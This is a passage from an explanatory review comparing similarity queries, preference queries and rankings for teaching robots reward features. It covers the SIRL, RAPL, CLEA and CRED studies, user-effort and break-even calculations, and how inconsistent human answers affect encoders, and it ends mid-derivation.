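The model also suggests a reply to Goodman. Born and colleagues cite a 1986 finding by Robert Nosofsky that distances on a map can match human judgements very well if each dimension has a weight that depends on the context. In the formula for $d$, this means context changes the weights $m_k$ but not the features $f_k$. A robot can handle this if its encoder has kept every feature, because its reward weights already change from day to day. The encoder would lose only features that had almost no weight in the context in which people answered.

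### What to tell the user

The person asking the questions can set that context through the instructions. If the question is only "Which two are most alike?", the user can answer by colour. Asking "Which two are most alike for today's steaming meal?" should stop the user from considering colour, but it also excludes laptop distance. The answer is then as narrow as a ranking and, unlike a ranking, doesn't show which end of a feature's range is better. Asking the user to think of all the occasions on which the robot might carry a drink should discourage grouping by colour while keeping both features that matter, although the user may well forget some occasions.

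Before the similarity queries, Bobu and colleagues told participants about the two features of interest, height above the table and distance from the laptop, and gave examples of what someone might want. They deliberately didn't assign anyone a preference until the queries were over. They acknowledge that they had almost "engineered" the participants' idea of what mattered. Their study therefore can't show which features people would have used unprompted or, since everyone received this kind of introduction, how much the wording mattered. They suggest a follow-up study with much less guidance, once people have robots at home and know from experience what they want from them.

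## Experiments that compare the two kinds of query

If a similarity answer can reflect all of a user's tasks while a preference answer reflects only one, an encoder trained on similarity answers should work better when the user's wishes change. Bobu and colleagues tested this with SIRL, first on simulated users and then on ten people. Their simulations come closest to a direct comparison of the two kinds of query, although the encoders received positions and angles rather than images.

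### Two simulated robots

In GridRobot, the simpler simulation, a robot carries a cup from one corner of a five-by-five grid to the opposite corner, past a laptop and two obstacles. A trajectory consists of 19 numbers, two for each of nine positions and one for the cup's final angle. The simulated user's preferences depend on four features: the distance to each of the three objects and how far the cup tilts. If the robot moves one square at a time, there are 70 routes between the two corners, and the seven possible angles bring the total to only 490 trajectories.

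JacoRobot is a seven-jointed arm at a table with a laptop and a person, and each trajectory has 2,037 numbers. The four features are the height of the robot's hand above the table, how upright the hand is, its horizontal distance from the laptop and its distance from the person. The distance from the person counts as shorter when the hand is in front of them than when it is to their side.

A program plays the user. For a similarity query, it computes the four features of all three trajectories and picks the two that are closest. For a preference query, it picks the trajectory with the higher weighted sum of features. Bobu and colleagues trained several encoders on the same number of answers, $N$, and compared them with two that used no answers at all:

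| Encoder | What it learned from |
|---|---|
| SIRL | $N$ similarity answers |
| One user | $N$ preference answers from a user who weights all four features equally |
| Ten users | $N/10$ preference answers from each of ten users with different weights |
| 50 users | $N/50$ preference answers from each of 50 users with different weights |
| Autoencoder | reconstructing the trajectory from its embedding |
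| Random | nothing, so its weights keep their random starting values |

They varied $N$ from 100 to 1,000, so each of the 50 users gave between 2 and 20 answers. Each embedding had six dimensions. Another version of SIRL started from the autoencoder's weights instead of random ones.

### What the two scores measure

Feature prediction error measures how well the true features can be read off an embedding. After freezing the encoder, the researchers fit a linear map from the six numbers to the four features, using 80% of a set of trajectories, and measure the mean squared error on the other 20%:

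$$\text{FPE}=\frac{1}{4n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert W\phi(\tau_i)+b-f(\tau_i)\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $f(\tau_i)$ is the list of true features, rescaled to a common range, and $W$ and $b$ define the fitted map. If a trajectory's features are 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 and the map predicts 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, its error is $(0.01+0.04)/4$, or 0.0125.

A low error shows that the encoder kept the relevant features, but not that it dropped the distractors. An encoder that used four of its numbers for the true features and two for distractors would get a perfect score, because the linear map can ignore the last two.

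Test preference accuracy is closer to how a robot would use the encoder. The researchers build a new reward network on top of the encoder, train it on 10 to 190 preference answers from one user, and count how often it predicts that user's choice between two unseen trajectories. Guessing gives 50%. They repeat this for 20 simulated users with randomly chosen weights and average the results. Distractors can lower this score because a reward trained on few answers may rely on them, but only if their chance correlation with the user's choices is weaker in the test pairs than in the training pairs.

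### What happened in simulation

In both simulations, SIRL's encoder had a lower feature prediction error than all the others once it had enough answers. With 1,000 answers, it also led to the most accurate rewards. The number of similarity answers hardly affected accuracy in GridRobot, where even 100 seemed to be enough. That is unsurprising if there are only a few hundred trajectories, because 100 queries contain 300, counting repeats.

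JacoRobot required far more similarity answers. With 100, rewards built on SIRL's encoder performed no better than random, which Bobu and colleagues attribute to freezing the encoder before it had learned anything useful. Starting from the autoencoder only raised the result to the autoencoder's level. The preference-trained encoders also performed as if they had not been trained on any answers. SIRL began to outperform the other encoders at 500 answers. A user who gives 100 similarity answers might therefore get no benefit unless the encoder has already been trained on other people's answers.

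The autoencoder was a reasonable starting point in GridRobot, where it helped SIRL, but it did badly in JacoRobot and made SIRL worse. In JacoRobot, it had to compress 2,037 input values into six numbers, which may have retained little information about the distance to the laptop.

More surprisingly, a random network often did better than an encoder trained on preferences. In GridRobot, the encoder trained on 50 users predicted the true features worse than the random one did, and the encoder trained on ten users did better than those trained on one or 50. Bobu and colleagues suggest that preference training picks up features that happen to correlate with the answers, and that this bias makes the network a worse starting point than an unbiased one.

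A simpler explanation for the single-user result is that a user who weights all four features equally teaches the encoder only their sum. If the features vary independently and by the same amount, knowing the sum reduces the squared error on each feature by only a quarter compared with always guessing the average. This encoder could hardly have scored well on feature prediction, however many answers it received.

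Ten users with different weights can together reveal all four features, so the same explanation doesn't apply to their encoder. But with 100 answers in total, each user gives only ten, and each needs a separate reward function. Training may also have encouraged overfitting, because the preference encoders were trained for 5,000 passes through their answers with a loss that, unlike the triplet loss, never reaches zero. A penalty on large rewards would have limited the problem, but it's hard to tell by how much.

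### How far the simulations favoured similarity

The simulated user judged similarity on exactly the four features that the researchers later tested, and ignored everything else in the 2,037 numbers, such as the position of the elbow. The preference answers didn't depend on these distractors either, so this alone doesn't make the comparison unfair. But each similarity answer weighted all four features equally, which is the best case for similarity queries and probably not how people answer. The researchers could easily have simulated a user who also considers the elbow, or who barely notices whether the hand is upright, to see how quickly SIRL's advantage shrinks.

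Comparing equal numbers of answers also doesn't equalize information or user effort. A similarity answer can carry 58% more information than a preference answer, but the user has to watch three trajectories instead of two. Answering 1,000 preference queries therefore means watching about as many trajectories as answering 667 similarity queries. No encoder in the comparison learned from rankings of three trajectories, which can carry even more information than similarity answers. The simulations show that similarity answers beat pairwise preferences under these conditions, but not that they beat rankings.

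Despite its name, the random network in the accuracy test was an ordinary reward network trained from scratch on one user's preferences, because Bobu and colleagues froze only SIRL's encoder. That encoder had been trained on up to 1,000 additional answers. Dividing the full 1,000 among the 20 test users adds 50 answers each, so a fair comparison for SIRL with 70 preference answers per user would be a network trained from scratch on 120. If only one user used the encoder, the fair comparison would be a network trained on 1,070. Whether SIRL saves effort therefore depends on how many users or tasks share the encoder.

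No robot acted on any of these rewards, either, and high accuracy on test pairs doesn't guarantee good behaviour, as with the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

### Ten people and two features

For the user study, Bobu and colleagues simplified JacoRobot by removing the simulated person, which left two features: height above the table and distance from the laptop. They recruited ten people aged 20 to 28 from their campus (six men, three women and one non-binary person), most with a technical background. Participants watched the arm on a screen, where they could replay its movements, turn the view and see the path of the hand drawn as a line.

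Each participant answered 100 similarity queries, and the encoder learned from all 1,000 answers together. The participants then received a scenario with a particular preference, such as keeping the arm high because there was smoke in the kitchen, and answered 100 preference queries. For each person, the researchers trained a reward on 70 of these answers and tested it on the other 30, repeating this with 50 different splits.

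The only opponent was a random encoder, which the researchers chose because it had been the best realistic alternative in simulation. SIRL's feature prediction error was about half as large, a difference with a p-value below 0.0001. The accuracy results were less decisive:

| Whose preferences the reward learned | Test of SIRL against the random encoder | Share of the variation in accuracy that the encoder explains |
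|---|---|---|
| Participants who also gave similarity answers | F(1, 18) = 6.02, p = 0.025 | 25% |
| A participant whose similarity answers the encoder never saw | F(1, 18) = 4.75, p = 0.043 | 21% |
| Ten simulated users | F(1, 18) = 16.11, p < 0.001 | 47% |

The percentages in the last column are calculated from the F values. SIRL was more accurate on average in all three tests, but by much less than in simulation.

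The middle row is the most relevant to reusing an encoder. The researchers trained the encoder ten times, each time leaving out one person's similarity answers, and then taught it that person's preferences. Accuracy was almost the same as when that person's answers were included. If this holds more widely, a manufacturer could train an encoder on one group of people and sell the robot to another. However, each new user in this test came from the same campus as the others, had heard the same description of the same two features, and was assigned a preference that concerned only those features. The test therefore provides little evidence about customers who care about other features, such as the tilt of the mug.

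I would also treat the p-values with some caution. The tests treat the 20 accuracy scores, ten for each encoder, as separate, although both sets come from the same ten people. A paired test, which compares each person's two scores directly, would fit the design better and could make the result look stronger or weaker. The ten encoders in the middle row also share most of their training data. Because the study pooled all the participants' answers, it can't show how much the encoder would change if ten other people had answered.

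A larger gap is that the study didn't train an encoder on the participants' preference answers. It therefore shows that real people's similarity answers are better than no answers, but only the simulations suggest that they are also better than preference answers. A random encoder was a defensible baseline given how well it had done, but using it assumed that the methods would rank the same with people as with a program that never makes mistakes.

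### A test on images, with the opposite result

In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) compared triplet training with preference training on images. Their triplets are rankings of the kind RAPL uses, and a program supplied all the answers from the true reward. Unlike SIRL's experiment, theirs therefore compares two ways of learning from judgements of what is better and contains no similarity queries.

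The task, from a set of simulated tests called X-MAGICAL, is to push three blocks into a coloured zone. The robot can have one of four bodies: a short, medium or long stick, or a gripper. Mattson and colleagues trained each method on 600 videos from three of the bodies, and many of these videos showed poor attempts. They then used the reward each method learned to train a robot with the fourth body, the medium stick. Each network was a ResNet-18 with a new last layer, much like RAPL's.

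The table shows how well each learned reward ordered pairs of 400 new videos of the medium stick, and how well a robot trained on that reward did:

| Method | Simulated human input | Pairs ordered correctly | Robot's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward prediction | 5,000 preferences | 85% | best of the methods using mixed-quality videos |
| Aligning the stages of videos within quality groups | about 600 ratings | 71% | slightly below direct prediction |
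| Triplets from rankings | 128,000 rankings | 67% | poor |
| Classifier that recognises the finished task | examples of the goal | 76% | poor |
| Aligning the stages of all the videos | examples of the goal | 75% | worst, with no block close to the zone |
| Aligning the stages of successful videos only | successful demonstrations | 84% | best overall |

Triplet training did badly even though it used more than 25 times as many answers as direct prediction. A change of body can't be the main reason, because the triplet reward ordered only 55% of pairs correctly for the short stick, which it had seen in training. Mattson and colleagues are inconsistent in comparing the triplet-trained robot with the one trained on the goal classifier. They write in one passage that the two perform about equally, and in another that the triplet-trained robot is far better. Everywhere else, including in their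 explanation of the failure, they describe the triplet-trained robot's performance as poor.

This contradicts RAPL's results, where the triplet encoder succeeded and direct prediction failed. Mattson and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: their videos came from agents with different bodies and varied in quality, and they compared embeddings using Euclidean distance instead of optimal transport.

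The formula in the 2024 paper suggests a third possible explanation. RAPL requires the second-best video to be closer to the best than the worst video is, whereas the 2024 formula requires the second-best video to be closer to the best than to the worst. If three videos end with 3, 1 and 0 blocks in the zone, RAPL's condition holds because the best video is 2 blocks from the second-best and 3 from the worst. The 2024 condition fails because the second-best video is 2 blocks from the best and only 1 from the worst. This may be a misprint, since the accompanying text calls the best video the anchor and the worst one the negative, as RAPL does. But if the program followed the printed formula, many of its constraints were wrong, and that alone might explain the result.

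The number of answers may matter too. Tian and colleagues used 150 rankings, or 450 pairs, for direct prediction, compared with 5,000 pairs here. Turning rankings into similarity constraints could be useful when answers are scarce but unnecessary when they are plentiful. The two groups used different tasks, and neither varied the number of answers enough to find where one method would overtake the other.

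The triplet method rewards a robot for bringing its current image close to an average goal image in the embedding. In another test, Mattson and colleagues trained a reward of the same form directly on preferences. The resulting robot did about as well as the one with an unrestricted reward, which suggests that the problem lay in how the triplets trained the encoder rather than in the form of the reward.

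The table also affects how to interpret the results of SIRL, whose second score is the accuracy of predicted preferences. The goal classifier ordered more pairs correctly than the method with quality groups, 76% against 71%, but the robot trained with it performed much worse. Even direct prediction, which ordered 85% correctly, produced a robot that swept as many blocks as it could into the zone in one push and seldom went back for the rest. A lead of a few percentage points in test preference accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which encoder a robot should use.

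### Real people and video

*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* comes closer to the missing experiment, because real people supplied the training data and some of the behaviours were videos. The encoders learned from data on 25 people browsing videos, sounds and head movements. Another 42 people then each completed ten rounds of ranking five behaviours. The researchers used 70% of each person's data to train a reward and the rest to test it.

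For videos and sounds, the most accurate rewards came from an encoder that combined triplet training with autoencoder training. For head movements, a random network tied for first with two of the triplet-trained encoders. The same awkward result appeared in SIRL's simulations, but this test used real people's rankings.

The study also measured how quickly a simple weighted-sum reward converged on each person's favourite behaviour, for three kinds of behaviour and five sizes of embedding. An encoder trained with triplets did best in 13 of the 15 cases, but in 12 of those 13 it combined the triplets with some form of autoencoder. Triplets alone beat a variational autoencoder, which needs no human data, in only six of the 15 cases. So triplets were a useful addition to a general-purpose encoder but not a reliable replacement for one. In JacoRobot, by contrast, starting SIRL from an autoencoder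 made it worse. Whether an autoencoder helps probably depends on how much of the raw input is relevant.

The study did not include an encoder trained on odd-one-out answers or on rankings, both of which show what matters to people more directly than browsing does. Someone may open a video because it is puzzling or because it is close to what they want, and the triplet loss does not distinguish between these reasons.

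People have also taught an image encoder about similarity by sorting images into groups. Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, wanted to find out what patterns a swarm of simple simulated robots can form. Their method shows a person a small greyscale image of the robots' paths and asks which known group it belongs to, or whether it is something new. They call these similarity queries, although the person never compares three behaviours. The program builds the triplets from the groups afterwards, so it gets many more triplets from each answer. Thirty images sorted into three groups of ten yield 2,700 triplets, while thirty odd-one-out answers yield thirty.

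The whole method found 19% more kinds of behaviour than an earlier one with hand-designed features when the robots had two sensors, and 3% more when they had one. Sorting into groups works when there are distinct patterns to name. It suits a household robot less well, because the height of a mug varies continuously and any boundary between "low" and "high" would be arbitrary. Mattson and Brown did not compare their encoder with one trained on rankings.

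As of October 2026, no published study appears to have collected real people's answers to both similarity queries and ranking queries about robot behaviour and trained an image encoder on each set. Such a study would have to give both methods the same videos and the same amount of users' time, and include distractors whose link to the relevant features changes at test time. It would also need to test the encoders on preferences that the rankings did not cover, where similarity answers should have an advantage.

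Ten participants would probably be too few to detect a difference between the two encoders. If that difference were half as large as the difference between SIRL and the random encoder in the first row of the user-study table, a study of the same size and design would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

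## How much work each query asks of the user

The effort of teaching a robot depends on how many clips the user watches, how hard each judgement is and how many queries the robot needs. Most experiments so far count only queries, which is a poor measure of effort when one query is a choice between two clips and another is a ranking of twenty.

### Time spent watching

If every clip lasts ten seconds and the user watches each one to the end, a hundred similarity queries take 50 minutes of viewing and a hundred preference queries take about 33. Ranking 20 clips orders all 190 pairs, and watching each clip once takes only 3 minutes and 20 seconds. But few people could remember 20 similar robot movements well enough to sort them. A user who instead places each clip by binary search, rewatching both clips for each comparison, needs up to 69 comparisons and 23 minutes.

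| Request | Viewing time | Most information it can give | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference query | 20 seconds | 1 bit | 3.0 |
| Similarity query | 30 seconds | 1.58 bits | 3.2 |
| Ranking of three | 30 seconds | 2.58 bits | 5.2 |
| Ranking of 20, each clip watched once | 3 min 20 s | 61 bits | 18 |
| Ranking of 20, by binary search | 23 minutes | 61 bits | 2.7 |

Ranking 20 clips gives 190 pairwise comparisons but only about 61 bits of information, because most of the comparisons follow from the others. A similarity query gives more information than a preference query, but the user has to watch three clips instead of two, so it gives only slightly more per clip. Ranking three clips gives much more per clip than either. Information from rankings and similarity queries isn't interchangeable, though, because a ranking reflects only what the user wants at the time.

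Real viewing times will be shorter when clips play side by side and longer when users replay them. Participants in the SIRL study had 500 trajectories to look at, 300 for the similarity queries and 200 for the preference queries. Bobu and colleagues added the line showing the hand's path because they found it made comparison easier. The line shows the whole path at a glance, but not how fast the hand moved or how far it tilted.

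### Measured times and workload

The time estimate from RAPL's tests on a real robot is much higher. Tian and colleagues report that collecting 200 preference rankings for one task takes about a day. If that means eight working hours, each ranking takes 2.4 minutes, nearly five times the 30 seconds of viewing assumed above. They don't say how that time was divided, so it may include recording the videos. At the same pace, the 20 rankings that RAPL used would take 48 minutes.

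At that rate, a person would need about an hour to provide the 25 rankings that gave RAPL a 45% success rate in simulation, and about six hours to provide the 150 that gave it 70%.

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, measured the burden on people for whom it matters most. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen. They then expressed their preferences about its speed, how close it should come and how often it should notify them. Each person tried three methods, in varying order:

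| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire with preset levels | 4 min 10 s on average |
| Comments in the user's own words | 6 min 16 s on average |
| Comparing pairs of settings | about 41 of 153 comparisons after 30 minutes, when the researchers stopped it |

The pairwise comparisons took about 44 seconds each, so all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. Participants also rated each method on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload survey covering mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Comments scored better than pairwise comparisons on every scale, and better than the questionnaire on mental and physical demand, despite taking two minutes longer. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for comments than for the questionnaire, which Shankar and colleagues attribute to one participant who had just finished the pairwise comparisons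 and was exhausted.

The pairwise method was especially demanding. It has the user compare all 153 pairs among 18 options because people's preferences can be circular. A consistent user could rank 18 options by binary search with at most 59 comparisons, but at the same pace this would take about 43 minutes, which is still a long time for someone who tires easily.

The comments were used for an easier task than similarity answers are. A large language model (LLM) turned the comments into rules for three settings that the researchers had chosen in advance, whereas an encoder has to learn features that nobody has listed. Shankar and colleagues also didn't test whether the comments led to better robot behaviour than the other methods did, partly because nobody finished the pairwise comparisons.

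### Trading one feature against another

A short query can still be hard to answer. Suppose a similarity query shows videos A, B and D from the earlier example. Compared with A, the mug in B is 40 cm closer to the laptop but at the same height, and the mug in D is 20 cm higher but at the same distance from the laptop. To pick the most similar pair, the user has to decide whether moving 40 cm closer to the laptop is a bigger change than moving 20 cm higher. Some participants in the SIRL study struggled with this kind of trade-off, even though they had only two features to think about.

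A preference query about B and D would be easy on the favourite-mug day, because B is lower and nothing else matters. It would be harder on a day when the user cares about both features. Bobu and colleagues suspect that both kinds of query become difficult when several important features change at once. Similarity queries are harder in one respect, because a user who has all their tasks in mind can't ignore a feature just because it doesn't matter today.

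The difficulty may also have affected the encoder. SIRL's rewards were slightly more accurate for the six participants whose assigned preference involved both height and distance from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues think this may mean the encoder had mixed the two features. They suggest presenting triplets in rounds, each based on the encoder's current estimate of the important features, so that later questions can focus on particular ones. They haven't tried this, and triplets that isolate a single difference may draw users' attention to something they would otherwise have ignored.

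Triplets also seem to be slower than other ways of asking about similarity. In *Learning Perceptual Kernels for Visualization Design*, Demiralp, Bernstein and Heer (2014) measured how similar people find the visual elements used in charts. They compared triplets with rating pairs and with arranging the items in space. Triplets gave the most consistent results but took more time and cost more money than either of the others. For a robot's designer, the extra time may be worthwhile if inconsistent answers would otherwise mean asking more questions.

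### Getting more from one screen

*HITs*, or human intelligence tasks, are small jobs for paid online workers. *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons* (2014) proposes showing the worker one image above a grid of $n$ others and asking for the $k$ most similar to it. Each chosen image is then closer to the one above the grid than each rejected image is, which gives $k(n-k)$ triplets. Choosing four images from a grid of twelve gives 32 triplets.

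The paper argues that researchers should judge such methods by how much human time they take, not by the number of triplets. This makes sense because a user choosing four images from a grid of twelve has only 495 possible answers, so each answer carries at most 9 bits, however many triplets it produces. The grid also uses some images in more triplets than others.

Grids work well for photographs because people can take them in at a glance. The same grid filled with ten-second clips would take 130 seconds to watch and yield about 4.1 bits per minute. An ordinary similarity query yields 3.2, so the gain would be far less than 32-fold. It would be larger if a still picture or a drawn path could replace each clip.

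### When similarity training pays for itself

Similarity answers have one economic advantage over preferences: the robot can pool them across people and reuse them for later tasks. Suppose training the encoder takes $S$ similarity answers, each costing $c_s$ seconds of someone's time. Without the encoder, a new reward needs $p_0$ preference answers. With it, the same accuracy takes $p_1$, and each preference answer costs $c_p$ seconds. Over $T$ tasks, the total cost is

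$$T p_0 c_p \ \text{ without the encoder, and } \quad S c_s + T p_1 c_p \ \text{ with it.}$$

Similarity training therefore saves time when

$$S c_s < T\,(p_0-p_1)\,c_p.$$

The left side is the time spent once on the encoder. The right side is the time the encoder saves per task, multiplied by the number of tasks. If two users each teach the robot a different reward, that counts as two tasks.

Suppose an encoder needs 1,000 similarity answers at 30 seconds each, or 8 hours and 20 minutes in total. If it reduces the preference answers needed for each task from 120 to 70, at 20 seconds each, it saves about 17 minutes per task. After 30 tasks, the time saved equals the time spent on similarity answers. If ten people share the similarity queries equally, each spends 50 minutes on them and saves that much time after teaching the robot three tasks.

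The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as these invented cases show:

| Preference answers saved per task | Time per similarity answer | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 seconds | 15 |
| 50 | 30 seconds | 30 |
| 50 | 45 seconds | 45 |
| 10 | 30 seconds | 150 |

The third row allows 15 seconds of hesitation per similarity query, which seems reasonable given how the SIRL participants struggled. The number of answers saved is the most uncertain figure, because the SIRL user study measured how much accuracy the encoder added with 70 preference answers, not how many more answers people would have needed to reach the same accuracy without it.

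Someone who buys a robot with a trained encoder doesn't have to answer any similarity queries, provided that an encoder trained on other people's answers works as well for them as it did for the held-out participants in the SIRL study. A manufacturer with thousands of customers could therefore justify collecting far more than 1,000 similarity answers, though even 1,000 would probably be too many for a single household that teaches its robot three or four tasks.

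Similarity training looks less attractive when compared with RAPL. Twenty rankings of three ten-second clips take 10 minutes to watch, while SIRL's 70 preference answers in the example take 23 minutes. On these figures, SIRL would take longer for any number of tasks, even if training its encoder took no viewing time. If RAPL needed 150 rankings per task, as in its main simulations, viewing would take 75 minutes per task, and similarity training would save time overall from the tenth task onwards. The comparison is rough because the two methods used different robots and inputs, and it leaves out the work of providing RAPL's demonstrations.

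### Learning from what users choose to open

Another way to reduce users' effort is to learn from things they do anyway. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (CLEA) took its triplets from the browsing of 25 people who were designing signals for a small home robot that finds lost items, for example to show that it was searching or had found something. They browsed a database of more than 8,000 behaviours.

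Participants could switch between two interfaces. In one, they chose a favourite from three options. In the other, they could filter and scroll through a list of up to a hundred options, then try the promising ones on the robot.

| Interface | Average number per person | Total time | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a favourite of three | 15 | 415 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Picking a behaviour to try | 73 | 654 seconds | 9 seconds |

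If a user spends about 45 seconds trying five behaviours out of a hundred, CLEA can form 23,275 different triplets of tried and ignored behaviours. As with the grid, most of these triplets are redundant, and the user's choice carries at most 26 bits. That is still many times more bits per second than any short query in the first table provides, and the user was designing a signal rather than doing extra work for the robot. However, choosing to open a behaviour is weaker evidence about similarity than a direct answer.

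The 27 seconds are a useful check on the estimated viewing time for three clips, although people were choosing a favourite rather than the most similar pair. Bobu and colleagues noticed that people took longer to answer similarity queries for some triplets than for others, but give no figures.

Browsing is fast only if people can tell from a preview what is worth opening. CLEA previewed each video with a single frame, each sound with a picture of its frequencies, and each head movement with a graph of the joint angles. A single frame would do little to show that a robot is carrying a mug too fast. The method also depends on curiosity, and people who already know their robot have less reason to explore. Similarity queries should suit them better, since they have had time to learn which features matter to them.

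### Choosing pairs that separate the possibilities

A robot can also get by with fewer queries if it chooses them well. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED* (Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design), do this for preference queries. The robot starts with a list of features and keeps track of which reward weights are still plausible. To choose a question, it

1. draws a varied set of plausible weights,
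2. works out the best trajectory for each set of weights, and
3. picks the two trajectories whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty the most.

In the mug example, one plausible reward might depend only on height and another only on distance from the laptop. If the laptop is in a far corner, both rewards lead to much the same path, so comparing them reveals nothing. CRED therefore also searches for a simulated scene in which the paths differ. It might move the laptop next to the direct route, so that the robot has to choose between a short, low path and a detour.

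In simulation, the correlation between the learned and true rewards passed 0.95 within four queries for landing a spacecraft and within ten for carrying a cup across a cluttered table. For a delivery robot choosing between road surfaces, learning took around 16 queries, and the correlation ended at about 0.91.

Tung and colleagues then gave 25 people six queries for each of two tasks. Participants heard which behaviour to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, so the researchers could compare the learned rewards with a known one. One of the two rival methods compared random movements in randomly varied scenes. The other varied the robot's current best guess. These are the medians:

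| Measure | CRED | Random movements | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true reward, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| "It was easy to choose" (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

All of CRED's leads were statistically significant except its lead over random movements in the tabletop correlation. On the delivery task, random movements had been competitive with CRED in simulation, but real people found them hard to interpret because the robot often wasn't heading for its goal. A simulated user answers a confusing question as easily as a clear one, so simulations can make confusing queries look efficient.

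### Telling the user what to look at

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) combines better-chosen queries with an explanation of what each query is meant to find out. The robot starts with a few demonstrations, which may not teach every feature well. For example, someone guiding the robot's arm as it carries a cup of coffee may take good care around the laptop but forget about how close the arm comes to people. The robot uses the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of what is irrelevant to the task to sort its features into well taught, unclear and irrelevant. It keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the unclear ones and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. The most informative preference queries are then those whose options differ in the unclear features. The robot can add a sentence asking the user to concentrate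 on those features.

In two simulated scenes, the better-chosen queries raised the quality of the robot's preferred trajectories over standard query selection by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%. When only one feature was unclear, explanations helped at first, but the reward got worse as the queries continued. The answers didn't include how to balance that feature against the rest.

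Twelve people then tried all four combinations, with and without the better-chosen queries and with and without explanations. Each person answered ten queries for each of two tasks in every combination, or 80 in total. Both changes improved the learned reward, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations reduced workload (p = 0.002), but the choice of queries did not (p = 0.985). People also found the queries easier with an explanation, but they didn't clearly prefer having one. One participant liked balancing the features, and another was unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot had named.

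The study gave the robot the correct list of unclear features, so it doesn't show how well the method works when the robot has to find them itself. If the robot identified the wrong feature, it would ask about that feature and direct the user's attention to it.

Merker and colleagues also compared their workload scores with those of 12 other people who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand was 3.8 for answering queries and 31.7 for moving the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for queries and 24.2 for moving the arm, a difference that could be due to chance. Answering queries takes less physical effort than giving demonstrations, but there is little evidence that it takes less thought.

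An explanation could also make similarity queries easier. For example, a user asked "Which two are most alike in how close they come to the laptop?" would not have to weigh one feature against another. But the robot could ask this only if distance from the laptop had already been identified as a feature, and the answer would provide no information about other features. The question would be a useful follow-up for a feature that the encoder represents poorly, but it would not help discover new ones.

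CRED and the targeted queries also start from a list of features, so they reduce the work of learning a reward, not of training an encoder. They could still make an encoder more worthwhile. Merker and colleagues note that the features may be learned, and SIRL's embedding has six numbers, close to the eight features listed in their simulations. If well-chosen pairs reduced the 70 preference answers in the earlier example to 10, and a robot without an encoder still needed 120, the encoder would save 110 answers per task instead of 50. It would then make up for the work of training it after 14 tasks instead of 30. Bobu and colleagues drew their similarity queries at random and suggest choosing those actively too. If that halved the 1,000 similarity answers, seven tasks would be enough.

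## What inconsistent answers do to the encoder

These savings assume that users answer correctly. The simulated users in most of the experiments so far never made a mistake, but real people contradict themselves and each other. They do so for several reasons, and a fix for one may not work for another.

### Why answers conflict

Many conflicts are probably near-ties. A user who wants the mug low may pick 11 cm over 10 cm because the difference hardly matters. In *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024) simulate such users by making the probability of choosing a trajectory proportional to $e^{-\beta\,\text{cost}}$, where the cost measures how poorly the trajectory fits the user's preferences. With $\beta=1$, the user picks the worse of two trajectories 47.5% of the time if their costs differ by 0.1, but only 5% of the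 time if they differ by 3. Nobody knows a new user's $\beta$ in advance, so Narcomey and colleagues also ask how well a model trained at one noise level performs at another.

Slips are as likely on easy questions as on hard ones. Someone who looks away or presses the wrong button may choose a mug at 40 cm over one at 5 cm. Users can also change their criterion during a session, for instance from height to colour.

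The way trajectories are shown can also mislead people. Bobu and colleagues report that some participants in the SIRL study found the flat-screen display deceptive and judged the similarity of the same trajectories differently from different viewpoints. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) had 31 people judge 25 pairs of robot drives in virtual reality, in first-person video and in video from above. For any two of these interfaces, people gave the same answer on 67% to 69% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

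Nobody judged a pair twice in the same interface, so it is unclear whether the interfaces caused the remaining disagreement. If every pair has a right answer and people get it wrong 20% of the time, two independent answers agree in $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of cases even if the interface has no effect.

When people changed their minds, though, they tended to choose shorter, straighter drives on a flat screen than in virtual reality, and sometimes drives that came closer to the person. De Heuvel and colleagues did not test these differences for significance. They also trained a navigation policy on the answers from each interface. The robot's closest distance to the person averaged 1.33 m with the virtual-reality policy and 1.20 m with the overhead-video policy. If the view caused that difference, collecting more answers from the same view won't average it out.

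Some apparent errors are real preferences. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to compare clips of a simulated arm opening a window, and displayed each clip's true reward above it. In comparisons like the one shown in the paper, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower reward, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. Cao and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Researchers who treat the programmed reward as the truth would count these answers as noise.

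People may also disagree because they want different things. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, cite realistic error rates of 5% to 38% and a 25% rate of disagreement between labellers. The disagreement rate is higher than the error rate because two labellers who each make independent mistakes 15% of the time disagree on about 25% of questions. The cited figures come largely from work on language models, so they are only a rough guide to robot videos.

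### One wrong answer in each loss

Suppose an encoder has placed the three mug videos sensibly along a line, with video 1 at 0, video 2 at 1 and video 3 at 6. The user slips and says that 1 and 3 are the most alike. With video 1 as the anchor $A$, video 3 becomes the positive $P$ and video 2 the negative $N$. The gradient of the triplet loss on the anchor is

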